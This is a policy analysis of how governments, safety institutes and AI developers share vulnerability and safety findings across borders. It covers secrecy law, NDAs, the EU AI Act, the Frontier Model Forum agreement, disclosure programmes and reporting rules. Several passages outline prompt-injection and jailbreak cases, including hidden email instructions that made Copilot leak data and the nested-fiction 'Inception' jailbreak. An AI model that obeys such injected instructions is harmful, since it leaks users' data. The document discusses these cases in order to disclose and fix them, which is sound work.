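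The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also issued a public warning on 22 June. According to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026), officials said that advanced AI was about to greatly strengthen hackers' abilities and called for urgent action. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the UK and Canada promise to share more information on frontier risks and possibly coordinate evaluations, which would let each see at least the other's results.

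### Sending a secret finding to another government

An official who wants to send a classified finding to an ally would normally go through these steps:

1. Check for a security agreement. Governments that exchange secrets regularly usually have a general security agreement, such as the one that the United States and Japan signed in 2007. It matches up the two countries' secrecy levels and obliges the recipient to protect the information to a similar standard, use it only for the agreed purpose and keep it from third countries. It doesn't oblige either side to share anything.
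2. Get permission from every originator. The originator is the agency or government that the information came from, and one report may have several.
3. Mark the countries that may receive it. American reports use labels such as "REL TO" followed by a list of countries, or "NOFORN" for no foreign nationals at all.
4. Confirm that the people receiving it have the right clearance and a need to know.
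5. Send it over an approved government network or by courier. Ordinary email is out of the question, even with encryption the sender trusts.

The originator keeps control of a finding after sharing it. If the UK institute adds its own tests to an NSA report, it can't send the combined document to Canada without American consent. It can send its own tests separately if they reveal nothing about the NSA's. A Traffic Light Protocol label is a request for similar restraint, but breaking originator control can be a crime, and the country responsible may lose future intelligence.

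These channels were built for intelligence agencies and armed forces. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, as saying that its partnership with the US government is "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes. Other founding members of the international network, such as Kenya and Singapore, are outside that alliance.

The realistic option for them is an unclassified summary. American intelligence agencies call this a "tearline": the secret report sits above a line, and a version that a wider group may have sits below it. In the router example, the lower part could identify the model version and the router, give the severity, and list what operators need to patch. It would leave out the navy, the intercepted message and the exact prompts. Officials should write the summary along with the original report, because getting every originator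 to approve one afterwards takes time. Deleting a few names isn't enough if the existence of the test is secret.

The Five Eyes warning shows how little a summary can contain when it has to suit everyone. A hospital could learn from it that the danger was growing, but not which model to worry about. In a more useful example, from nuclear safety, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, built a classifier in 2025 to detect suspicious conversations about nuclear weapons. Officials wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let them share it with the company, so its engineers could work on the safeguard without seeing weapons data.

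### Why a developer may be unable to read a report about its own model

A company has no right to read a classified report about a model just because it built the model. In the United States, an employee who reads the report must have a clearance and a need to know, and the company must have approval to hold classified documents and a secure place to keep them. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, who generally can't get an American clearance, although a limited form of access is available in special cases.

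A company may therefore have two or three people who know that a safeguard fails but can't tell the engineers who maintain it. Paraphrasing the finding doesn't help, because a paraphrase of classified information is also classified. If the engineers find the same flaw themselves, dated records of their tests would help show that their finding did not come from the classified report.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand. The paper would require the government to explain its evidence and reasoning in writing, with narrow deletions for national security, and to let the developer appeal to another authority. That would help a company facing a restriction, but an engineer trying to repair the model would still need the technical details, which officials are most likely to delete.

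Safety institutes abroad can have the same difficulty. The UK's institute is part of a government department that can clear its staff and store classified material. But Singapore named a university centre as its institute, and a university may have few cleared researchers. Singapore's intelligence service could receive an American report on a model and be unable to show it to the people best able to check it.

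### British and Chinese secrecy law

The UK marks information OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, but the marking alone doesn't determine whether disclosing the information is a crime. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, civil servants and government contractors commit an offence if they disclose certain information without authority and the disclosure is damaging, for example to defence or international relations. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they make any unauthorised disclosure about their work. The Act can also apply to outsiders who pass on what an official leaked to them, and it has no public-interest defence.

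The UK institute's staff are civil servants, so they need authority before they send a sensitive result abroad, even to a close ally. An independent British researcher who finds a jailbreak on a public model faces much less legal risk. The National Security Act 2023 carries a life sentence for disclosing protected information to help a foreign power, but only if the person knows, or should know, that their purpose is prejudicial to the country.

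China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, is broader. Its categories include economic and social development and science and technology, as well as defence and diplomacy. The revision also added a rule on "work secrets", which are information that state bodies produce in their work that isn't a state secret but would have "certain adverse effects" if it leaked. State bodies have considerable freedom to decide what counts, and a foreign institute has no reliable way to check.

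A Chinese government laboratory could plausibly treat ordinary test results as work secrets. A private developer such as DeepSeek is less directly exposed when it tests its own model, but it may hold restricted information if it works for the state or receives a regulator's test results. Illegally giving foreigners state secrets or "intelligence" is a serious crime in China, so the developer's staff have good reason to ask before answering a foreign tester's questions. The British rules also cause delay, but an official can at least ask whether a disclosure would do damage.

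### Whether the secrecy is worth its cost

Detailed results can guide attackers. A table showing which model is best at breaking into each kind of system would save a criminal weeks of trial and error. If officials publish the test questions, developers can train their models to do well or badly on them, and the test stops measuring anything. In his letter, Budd asks the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible but accepts that the NSA's expertise is critical and that adversaries may try to steal the technology.

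This argument is strongest before a model's release and for details an attacker could use directly. It weakens once attackers can run the same tests themselves. Also, not every warning includes instructions for an attack. For example, CEPA notes that the UK institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week, warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

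Secret results are hard to correct. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the same authority sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres already do classified work, so they could check the benchmarks without publishing them. However, an ally would still have to trust the assessments of American institutions.

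CEPA reports that governments don't want to rely on classified American assessments any more than on companies' own claims. An ally that doesn't want to rely on them has to repeat the tests. Some repetition is valuable, because two teams may catch errors that one would miss. But few people can do this work well, and a second institute that starts from nothing may spend weeks rediscovering what the first already found. Allied governments may still be affected by decisions based on the American assessments, such as a delayed launch or a model withdrawn from their hospitals.

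De Mooy suggests a workable compromise modeled on export control, where the US government has long published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and how long the reviews took, and a notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. These would help developers and Congress more than a foreign CSIRT, which needs to know about a particular model. For each reviewed model, the government could also send allied institutes the exact version, the test date and a broad capability level. These details would be of almost no use to an attacker but would help an institute with a small staff decide which model to test first.

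## Confidentiality duties, trade secrets and competition law

Most findings are never classified, but the people who hold them often have to keep them private. A tester may have signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, and an official who receives company information usually has a legal duty to protect it. Engineers at rival AI companies who want to warn each other also have to consider competition law.

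### What testing contracts usually forbid

Developers generally make outside testers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before giving them an unreleased model. Few of these contracts are public and the terms vary, but a typical one has most of these provisions:

- Everything the tester learns through the access is confidential, including the model's answers and sometimes the fact that the model exists.
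- The tester may use that information only for the agreed tests, so using it to warn another developer could be a breach.
- The tester needs written consent to show it to anyone outside a named team.
- The developer reviews any report before publication and can ask for deletions.
- The tester must return or destroy the material afterwards and stay silent about it for some years.

The review clause can give a developer the power to approve an evaluator's report. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports.

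NDAs normally exempt information that is already public, that the recipient already had or worked out independently, or that came from someone else without conditions. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) contains the same exceptions and requires evidence for a claim of independent work. So a tester who finds a jailbreak under an NDA isn't automatically free to discuss it once the developer releases the model, though a colleague who never had early access and finds the same jailbreak on the public version probably is.

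Testers can negotiate exceptions to confidentiality much more easily before signing a contract than after finding something alarming. A tester could ask that the contract list the institutes and CSIRTs that may receive serious findings and set a deadline for the developer's review. If the developer doesn't respond by the deadline, the contract could let the tester send those recipients the conclusion and severity rating.

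### Who owns a finding made under early access

Nobody owns the fact that a model has a flaw. The tester or the tester's employer normally owns the copyright in the report, unless the contract transfers the copyright to the developer. Owning the copyright doesn't entitle the tester to share the report, because the confidentiality clause still applies.

The developer may also claim the finding as a trade secret. A 2016 EU directive defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. US law defines it similarly. A description of how an unreleased model's safeguards work, and where they fail, could well qualify. The claim is weaker for a jailbreak that an independent researcher finds on a public model, because the directive treats testing a publicly available product as a lawful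 way to learn about it. The terms of use may still restrict the researcher.

EU and US trade secret law both protect some people who reveal secrets, but neither protection suits an ordinary warning to a foreign institute. The EU exception is for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in the public interest, and a model can be vulnerable to a jailbreak without any of these. The US exception covers confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to a lawyer or to federal, state or local officials, but doesn't mention foreign officials.

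### How an institute could lose its access

A safety institute that passes on a developer's secrets risks losing access to the developer's models, as well as a lawsuit. The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A developer that no longer trusts the institute can leave it out of the next round of tests.

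No institute is publicly known to have lost access for sharing too freely. The British institute lost some access in September 2026, but that was because the White House had asked that American agencies test new models first. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute regained access after 17 days. It had no legal means of getting it back sooner, and would have had none if it had lost access because of a leak.

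Developers that deny the institute access to their models also lose its help finding vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has found dozens by testing models before release. An institute therefore has some room to negotiate, and could ask developers to agree in advance which foreign institutes may see a serious finding and in how much detail.

An agreement between institutes doesn't replace the developer's consent. Under the Australian-Canadian memorandum, each side is expected to keep the other's information confidential, try to give reasonable notice before disclosing it, and tell any third party receiving it that it is confidential. The memorandum does not authorise the exchange of classified information, and it leaves intellectual property to separate contracts such as NDAs. It creates no legally binding rights, and the two governments can't take a dispute to court.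 If a developer's secrets leaked from the Australian side, the developer would have to seek a remedy under its own contract or trade-secret law.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, imposes a duty of confidentiality on the European Commission (including the AI Office), national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information.

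Under paragraph 2, the authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and exercise their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. If a foreign institute asks about an old incident, the authorities may already have deleted the logs.

Paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". This helps most inside the EU. It doesn't clearly create a new power to send confidential files to countries outside the EU. Paragraph 5 has a separate rule for those countries.

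Under paragraph 5, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU) where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with those authorities that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

The word "regulatory" could exclude many of the most useful recipients. The British institute and CAISI test models but don't regulate them, and Singapore's institute is based at a university. Even with an arrangement in place, the AI Office's lawyers might doubt that the Office could send these bodies a confidential file.

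Article 78 doesn't stop a developer from sharing its own information, so there is often another way to share a finding. If the AI Office learns from a developer that a safeguard has failed, and an institute in Tokyo needs to know, the Office can ask the developer to send the institute the report or to consent to the Office sending it. The Office can also issue a warning without confidential details. If the developer refuses, the institute may learn that the model has a serious problem but not how to reproduce it.

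The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left Article 78 unchanged. It gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as most leading chatbots, but limited the use of information collected with those powers to "the purpose of this Regulation". That purpose would probably cover working with a foreign regulator to enforce the AI Act, but it might not cover helping a foreign institute with general safety research.

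### Whether the EU has a confidentiality arrangement for AI

The EU doesn't appear to have published any confidentiality arrangement for AI of the kind that paragraph 5 requires. It has several looser agreements:

| Partner | What exists | What is public about confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | An administrative arrangement on AI safety from November 2024, covering information exchange and joint testing | The announcement describes no confidentiality terms |
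| Canada | A digital partnership, with a December 2025 promise of closer contact between the AI Office and Canada's institute | The joint statement mentions none |
| United States | A technical dialogue between the AI Office and the US institute, begun in July 2024 | Its stated aim was scientific exchange |
| Japan and South Korea | Digital partnerships that include AI | No arrangement for AI findings has been announced |

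The Singaporean agreement is the closest candidate. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced it in *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*. The signatories were a ministry and the Commission department that contains the AI Office. The full text could include confidentiality terms that are not in the announcement.

The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting* (2025) is more tentative. It raises only "the possibility of laying out more detailed cooperation in the future" on safety research.

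The EU's technical dialogue with the U.S. AI Safety Institute (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue*) was part of the work of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. According to *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026), that council is no longer active. The Commission said in April 2026 that it was discussing a new digital dialogue with Washington. In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was still calling for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

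In 2017 the EU signed a confidentiality commitment with the US Food and Drug Administration that lets the two sides exchange full reports of medicine-factory inspections, including trade secrets. A similar agreement for AI is a possible reform.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, has a parallel clause. It lets the Commission and member states exchange sensitive information with "relevant authorities" of countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. That wording is broader than "regulatory authorities" and could more easily include a foreign CSIRT or safety institute. The clause covers only information that officials obtain under that Act, so they can't use it to avoid Article 78.

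### Why rivals worry about competition law

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete. Exchanging information can also be illegal if it helps rivals predict and match each other's plans. EU fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, so company lawyers scrutinize proposed talks between engineers from rival firms.

Technical cooperation between competitors can break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies had held regular technical meetings, and the Commission accepted that some of their cooperation was legitimate.

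Competition law probably allows two AI developers to exchange a jailbreak so that both can block it. They would run a much greater legal risk if they agreed that neither would build stronger safeguards than the other, or that neither would release a model before a certain date. Developers might need legal advice before agreeing to delay a dangerous model, even if the delay would be good for safety.

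In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, because such technical details are very different from prices or business plans. That reasoning applies well to a jailbreak prompt, but less well to test results for an unreleased model, because they can show a rival what the developer is about to sell.

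### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025, the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement meant to let them exchange findings without breaching competition law or losing control of their intellectual property. The firms' experts and lawyers took about a year to decide its scope, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before that, the Forum had alerted researchers at other members to jailbreaks and threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. The agreement also lets members exchange information they don't want to publish.

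It covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats to the models, such as people trying to break in or manipulate them, and the methods they use.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Recipients may use shared information only for purposes on a list the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026. They can use it to detect threats, evaluate models, improve safeguards, monitor for misuse, plan incident response, check their own systems for flaws, do safety research, write internal safety policies and make model development safer. They can't use it to improve a product's general abilities or decide when to launch a product.

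These limits are a sensible response to the main legal worries. Prices and launch plans fall outside the three categories, and rivals promise not to commercially exploit a worrying capability that a member discloses. That promise is hard to police, because an engineer who learns that a rival's model can do something new can't forget that it is possible. No competition authority appears to have publicly reviewed the agreement.

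The Frontier Model Forum is also working out how widely to share different details. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary three-tier scheme for results of biological safety tests, which weighs the benefits of openness against the danger that publicity will give attackers ideas.

### What the Forum achieved in its first year

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this helped members make their models safer. It also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or cybersecurity that could have a harmless or harmful purpose.

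The update doesn't give the number of findings, an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning, or figures for how long warnings took. Outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or whether one or two make most of the contributions. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote in its assessment of AI companies that details of the agreement's "implementation and use are unclear", and the later update didn't clarify them.

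Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of developers passing flaw reports to competitors, which seems to conflict with the Forum's account. But outsiders would see little evidence of a private exchange. Publishing how many reports are shared each year, and the typical delay, would help resolve this without revealing any prompts.

The Forum's membership is a larger limitation for anyone outside the United States. The same six companies were members when its director, Meserole (2026), testified to Congress in June, and all six have American headquarters or an American parent. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring exchanges with governments. For now, the agreement helps member companies share findings with each other but does little to move those findings between countries, except through the members' own foreign offices.

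The Forum's members do not include xAI, France's Mistral, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with other companies. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, it listed duties to report unlawful content to the Chinese authorities but no exchange with other developers. Admitting Zhipu would be especially awkward because it is on the US Entity List. Developers outside the Forum depend on someone contacting them directly.

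### Whether companies claim too much as trade secrets

The Maltese lawyer Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that the AI Act makes it too easy for companies to avoid scrutiny by claiming trade secrets. In Gauci's view, a company can claim secrecy with little proof, while the authority has to show that it strictly needs the information and may have to argue for it in court. Even a weak claim can therefore delay an investigation.

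Gauci relies on a February 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had cited trade secrets in refusing to explain an automated assessment of a customer. The Court held that a company can't decide for itself whether to withhold such information. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. The ruling supports the principle that somebody independent should check a claim of secrecy, but it concerned an individual's rights under privacy law, so it doesn't give foreign institutes a right to AI findings.

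To speed up the process, Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify a secrecy claim. If they failed, the authority would automatically get access to the material in a secure setting. Gauci accepts that publishing the material could expose a company to copying, but distinguishes publication from showing it to a regulator in confidence.

The criticism goes too far in places. Article 78 limits what authorities may request and how they must protect it, but it doesn't let a company refuse a lawful request just by calling the information a trade secret. Gauci gives no example of an AI company obstructing an investigation in this way. Since July 2026 the AI Office has had clearer powers over the chatbots and other systems it supervises. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and seek fines for incomplete answers.

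The case for strong protection is that companies would share less without it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary exchange "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The Forum offers no measurements either, but its argument is convincing for the British institute and for the Forum itself, since companies can leave both arrangements at any time. It is less convincing for a regulator that can compel disclosure.

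Much of the dispute would disappear if developers had to say which parts of a finding are secret and why. A diagram of a safety filter may deserve years of protection, but the model's version number and the fact that its filter fails usually don't. A computer security incident response team abroad could start warning hospitals with just those two facts.

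## Reporting through vulnerability-disclosure programmes

Once a sender knows what it may disclose, it can report through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which software security has used for decades. The person who discovers a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes the details only after an agreed delay. Researchers routinely use CVD across borders, and many AI developers accept reports this way. However, CVD was designed for ordinary software, and the EU, China and the United States have each added an official system with its own rules.

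### From private report to publication

A typical case has five steps:

1. The finder sends the maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several makers, the finder can ask a coordinator to take over. This could be a national CSIRT or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, works out which versions have it and decides how urgent it is.
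3. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalogue of publicly known flaws. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228.
4. The maker writes a fix and distributes it.
5. The maker and the finder publish the details.

Hyperledger Besu, an open-source program that helps run the Ethereum blockchain, went through this process in 2026. The security firm CertiK had found weaknesses that could make computers running the program unstable. Faridi (2026) reports in *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* that the developers released a corrected version on 27 July and urged operators to install it. The full technical descriptions followed on 14 August, so operators had 18 days to update before attackers could read them.

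A CVE number lets a hospital in Japan and a CSIRT in Germany confirm that they are talking about the same flaw, though it doesn't show how serious the flaw is. Several hundred organisations, including many software makers, can issue numbers, but the US government pays for the central programme. The programme's contract nearly lapsed in April 2025, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database the following month.

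Finders usually set a deadline for disclosure so that a maker can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, allows 90. These delays protect users only if attackers don't discover the flaw first. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites a March finding by the security firm Mandiant that patches came an average of seven days after exploits.

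### Where AI findings fit badly

Some AI findings go through these steps without trouble. In 2025 the security firm Aim Labs showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number and fixed it on its own servers.

Jailbreaks are harder to handle, partly because they rarely have a single patch. In 2023 a team led by Andy Zou generated strings of characters that made chatbots answer forbidden questions, and told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing. The companies could block the published strings, but the same method could generate new ones. A developer can retrain the model, add a filter or watch for suspicious accounts. Each measure lowers the attack's success rate but may not bring it to zero, so the finder and the developer should agree early on what test a fix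 has to pass. If the model has open weights, the developer can release a safer version but can't recall copies already downloaded.

Models can also respond differently to the same prompt, which makes reports harder to confirm. Suppose a jailbreak works in 20% of attempts. A developer's analyst who tries it three times has about a 51% chance of never seeing it work (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and may close the report as false. The analyst would need 14 attempts for a better than 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The report should therefore give the number of attempts and successes, and any settings used. After the repair, even if the jailbreak fails in 100 further attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

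The same technique may defeat several developers' models, so whoever finds it may need to notify all of them. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) has a procedure for notifying several developers, because programs often share components. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a joint notice about a jailbreak called "Inception", which used nested fictional scenarios and worked on services including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and China's DeepSeek. This shows that a coordinator can handle such a case across borders, provided someone reports it to them.

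Many harmful failures are not security flaws. A chatbot may encourage a teenager to self-harm without any attacker or any weakness that a CVE entry could describe. A security team might reject a report of this as outside its remit, even if another team at the developer would want it.

### The FLARE-AI survey and its common format

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems from developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some of these consultations were user tests in which security researchers filed reports about real flaws they had found earlier.

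Many AI researchers did not know where to report. OpenAI has more than one reporting channel, and these can overlap. Google recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty scheme, and it directs complaints about harmful content elsewhere. The forms have between seven and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous, and nine allow public disclosure.

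Eight of the systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, including three of the four run by AI developers. But there is a lack of evidence that developers warn their competitors, and this coordination can be with a bounty platform or a supplier rather than a rival. When coordinators pass reports on, they have no shared machine-readable format, so each recipient has to sort the information again. Recipients said that knowing whether a flaw is already public was critical for deciding what to handle first, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include this question.

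FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built in response, starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can fill up to 30.

The form then produces a JSON-LD file, which labels each piece of information so that different organisations' software can interpret it the same way. The reporter can download the file and send it privately, or select recipients from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. If the report concerns a particular model, the system adds its developer to the list. FLARE-AI does not keep reports centrally by default, so a breach should not expose a collection of unfixed flaws.

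This would remove a lot of repetitive work. There is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues list that question as future research. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations, so the form may suit other countries less well. It also doesn't prepare statutory incident reports for regulators.

Sending a report to many recipients at once is risky because one file rarely suits them all and each new country may add legal restrictions. A reporter with a dangerous finding should probably send the version with working prompts only to the developers who must test them.

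### Bug bounties and legal protection

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd, both bounty platforms, while Google runs its own scheme. When OpenAI launched its bounty in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, saying that model safety problems are not discrete bugs it can fix directly. Developers have since paid for some jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2024, and OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for one that defeated its biological safeguards. These were special programmes with their own entry conditions, so a researcher can't assume that an ordinary jailbreak will earn a reward.

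The legal terms of a bounty scheme can matter more than the payment. Bypassing a computer's protections without permission is a crime in many countries, and developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards. Large bounty schemes usually include a safe harbour, a promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised if the tester follows the company's rules.

A company's safe-harbour promise binds only that company, so it doesn't cover a tester who tries the same prompt on a rival's model. A safe harbour written for security flaws may not protect research on bias or self-harm advice. Safe harbours don't bind prosecutors either. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, but that policy doesn't protect someone charged in another country.

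Permission to test a system does not necessarily include permission to share the findings. A scheme may pay only if the researcher stays silent until the company agrees to publication, and a researcher who warns a foreign institute before then could lose both the reward and the scheme's protection. As with a testing contract, a researcher who needs an exception would do best to ask before submitting. American platforms generally can't pay people in embargoed countries such as North Korea, which gives researchers there less reason to use them.

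### The EU's 24-hour warning

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report two kinds of event: actively exploited vulnerabilities, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the timetable:

- An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the event.
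- A fuller notification is due within 72 hours.
- A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. For a severe incident, the manufacturer has a month.

Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) explains that the reporting period starts once an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a "reasonable degree of certainty", and that weekends count towards it. The duty also covers products that were on the market before the Act.

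The Act covers an AI product if it is software or hardware that connects to a device or network and someone supplies it commercially in the EU. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. So a coding agent installed on a laptop is probably covered, along with the developer's model that it relies on, which runs on a remote server. A chatbot that people use only through a website generally isn't. Whether the Act covers model weights alone is less certain, because it defines software as computer code and weights are closer to data. Medical devices have separate rules.

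Even if the product qualifies, most red-team results do not have to be reported. Freshfields describes active exploitation as a malicious actor using the flaw in a system without its owner's permission, which excludes good-faith testing. A criminal who uses hidden text to make an agent email its user's files to a stranger fits that description well. It is less clear whether the description covers a criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot to write phishing emails, because the chatbot's own data and functions may still be secure.

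Manufacturers file once, through a single online platform. The notification goes to the CSIRT of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally receives it at the same time. The CSIRT passes it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, CSIRTs also give some of the information to the authorities that enforce the Act.

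Under the Act, the CSIRT that first receives a notification may delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, especially if the manufacturer asks for a delay because the information is sensitive. This can include flaws still going through coordinated disclosure. The delay can last only as long as strictly necessary, and the CSIRT must tell ENISA why it is delaying and when it expects to share the notification. Delegated Regulation 2026/881 specifies the acceptable grounds, which broadly concern the danger of spreading the information, a receiving CSIRT's ability to keep it confidential, and the security of the platform itself.

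In a narrower set of cases, ENISA at first gets only an outline, for example when the manufacturer reports that wider circulation would create an imminent high risk.

These notifications stay inside the EU unless officials have a confidentiality arrangement with the foreign recipient. But the manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. A hospital in Brazil that uses the same agent is therefore more likely to hear from the manufacturer than from a European CSIRT.

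### China's 2021 vulnerability rules

China's rules on vulnerabilities in "network products", which include hardware and software, took effect in September 2021. Vendors must share vulnerability reports with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. This duty applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw, unlike the European one.

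English-language accounts disagree about who has to report flaws in China. The two-day rule in Article 7 applies to the providers of products. Article 6, which HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* summarises, only "encourages" other organisations and individuals to report flaws to the provider. However, Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) says anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government, and Lawfare also describes a duty on researchers. The Chinese text of Article 4 forbids collecting or publishing vulnerability information illegally, though summaries can suggest a complete ban.

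The limit on foreign recipients is much stricter. People and organisations that discover or collect vulnerabilities may not give undisclosed ones to anyone abroad except the product's provider. They can warn an American developer about a flaw in its own product, but they can't tell CERT/CC, the UK's AI Security Institute or a foreign company whose model has the same flaw if they haven't tested that model. The rules also restrict publication before a fix exists, so a researcher can't easily avoid the limit by publishing the flaw.

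None of these rules were written for language models, and no AI-specific amendment appears to have been published. Changes to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for closer monitoring of AI risks but leave unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the 2021 rules. A flaw that lets an attacker steal data through an AI app almost certainly counts as one. A cautious Chinese tester would probably assume that the rules also apply to a prompt that merely makes a model produce forbidden text.

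### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

The June 2026 executive order required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The order's text in the Federal Register covers coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities, checking them, and prioritising fixes. The clearinghouse mostly handles flaws that AI has found in other software, not flaws in AI models. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a router, that flaw is within the clearinghouse's scope, but it is not clear that the jailbreak is.

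The government launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Reports come in through VINCE, an existing platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Participation is voluntary, and VINCE still handles ordinary disclosure.

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. A system to distribute them without leaks was still being built, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. As of early December, officials do not appear to have published how many vulnerabilities Gold Eagle has received or helped to fix, so outsiders cannot measure any useful work it may have done in private.

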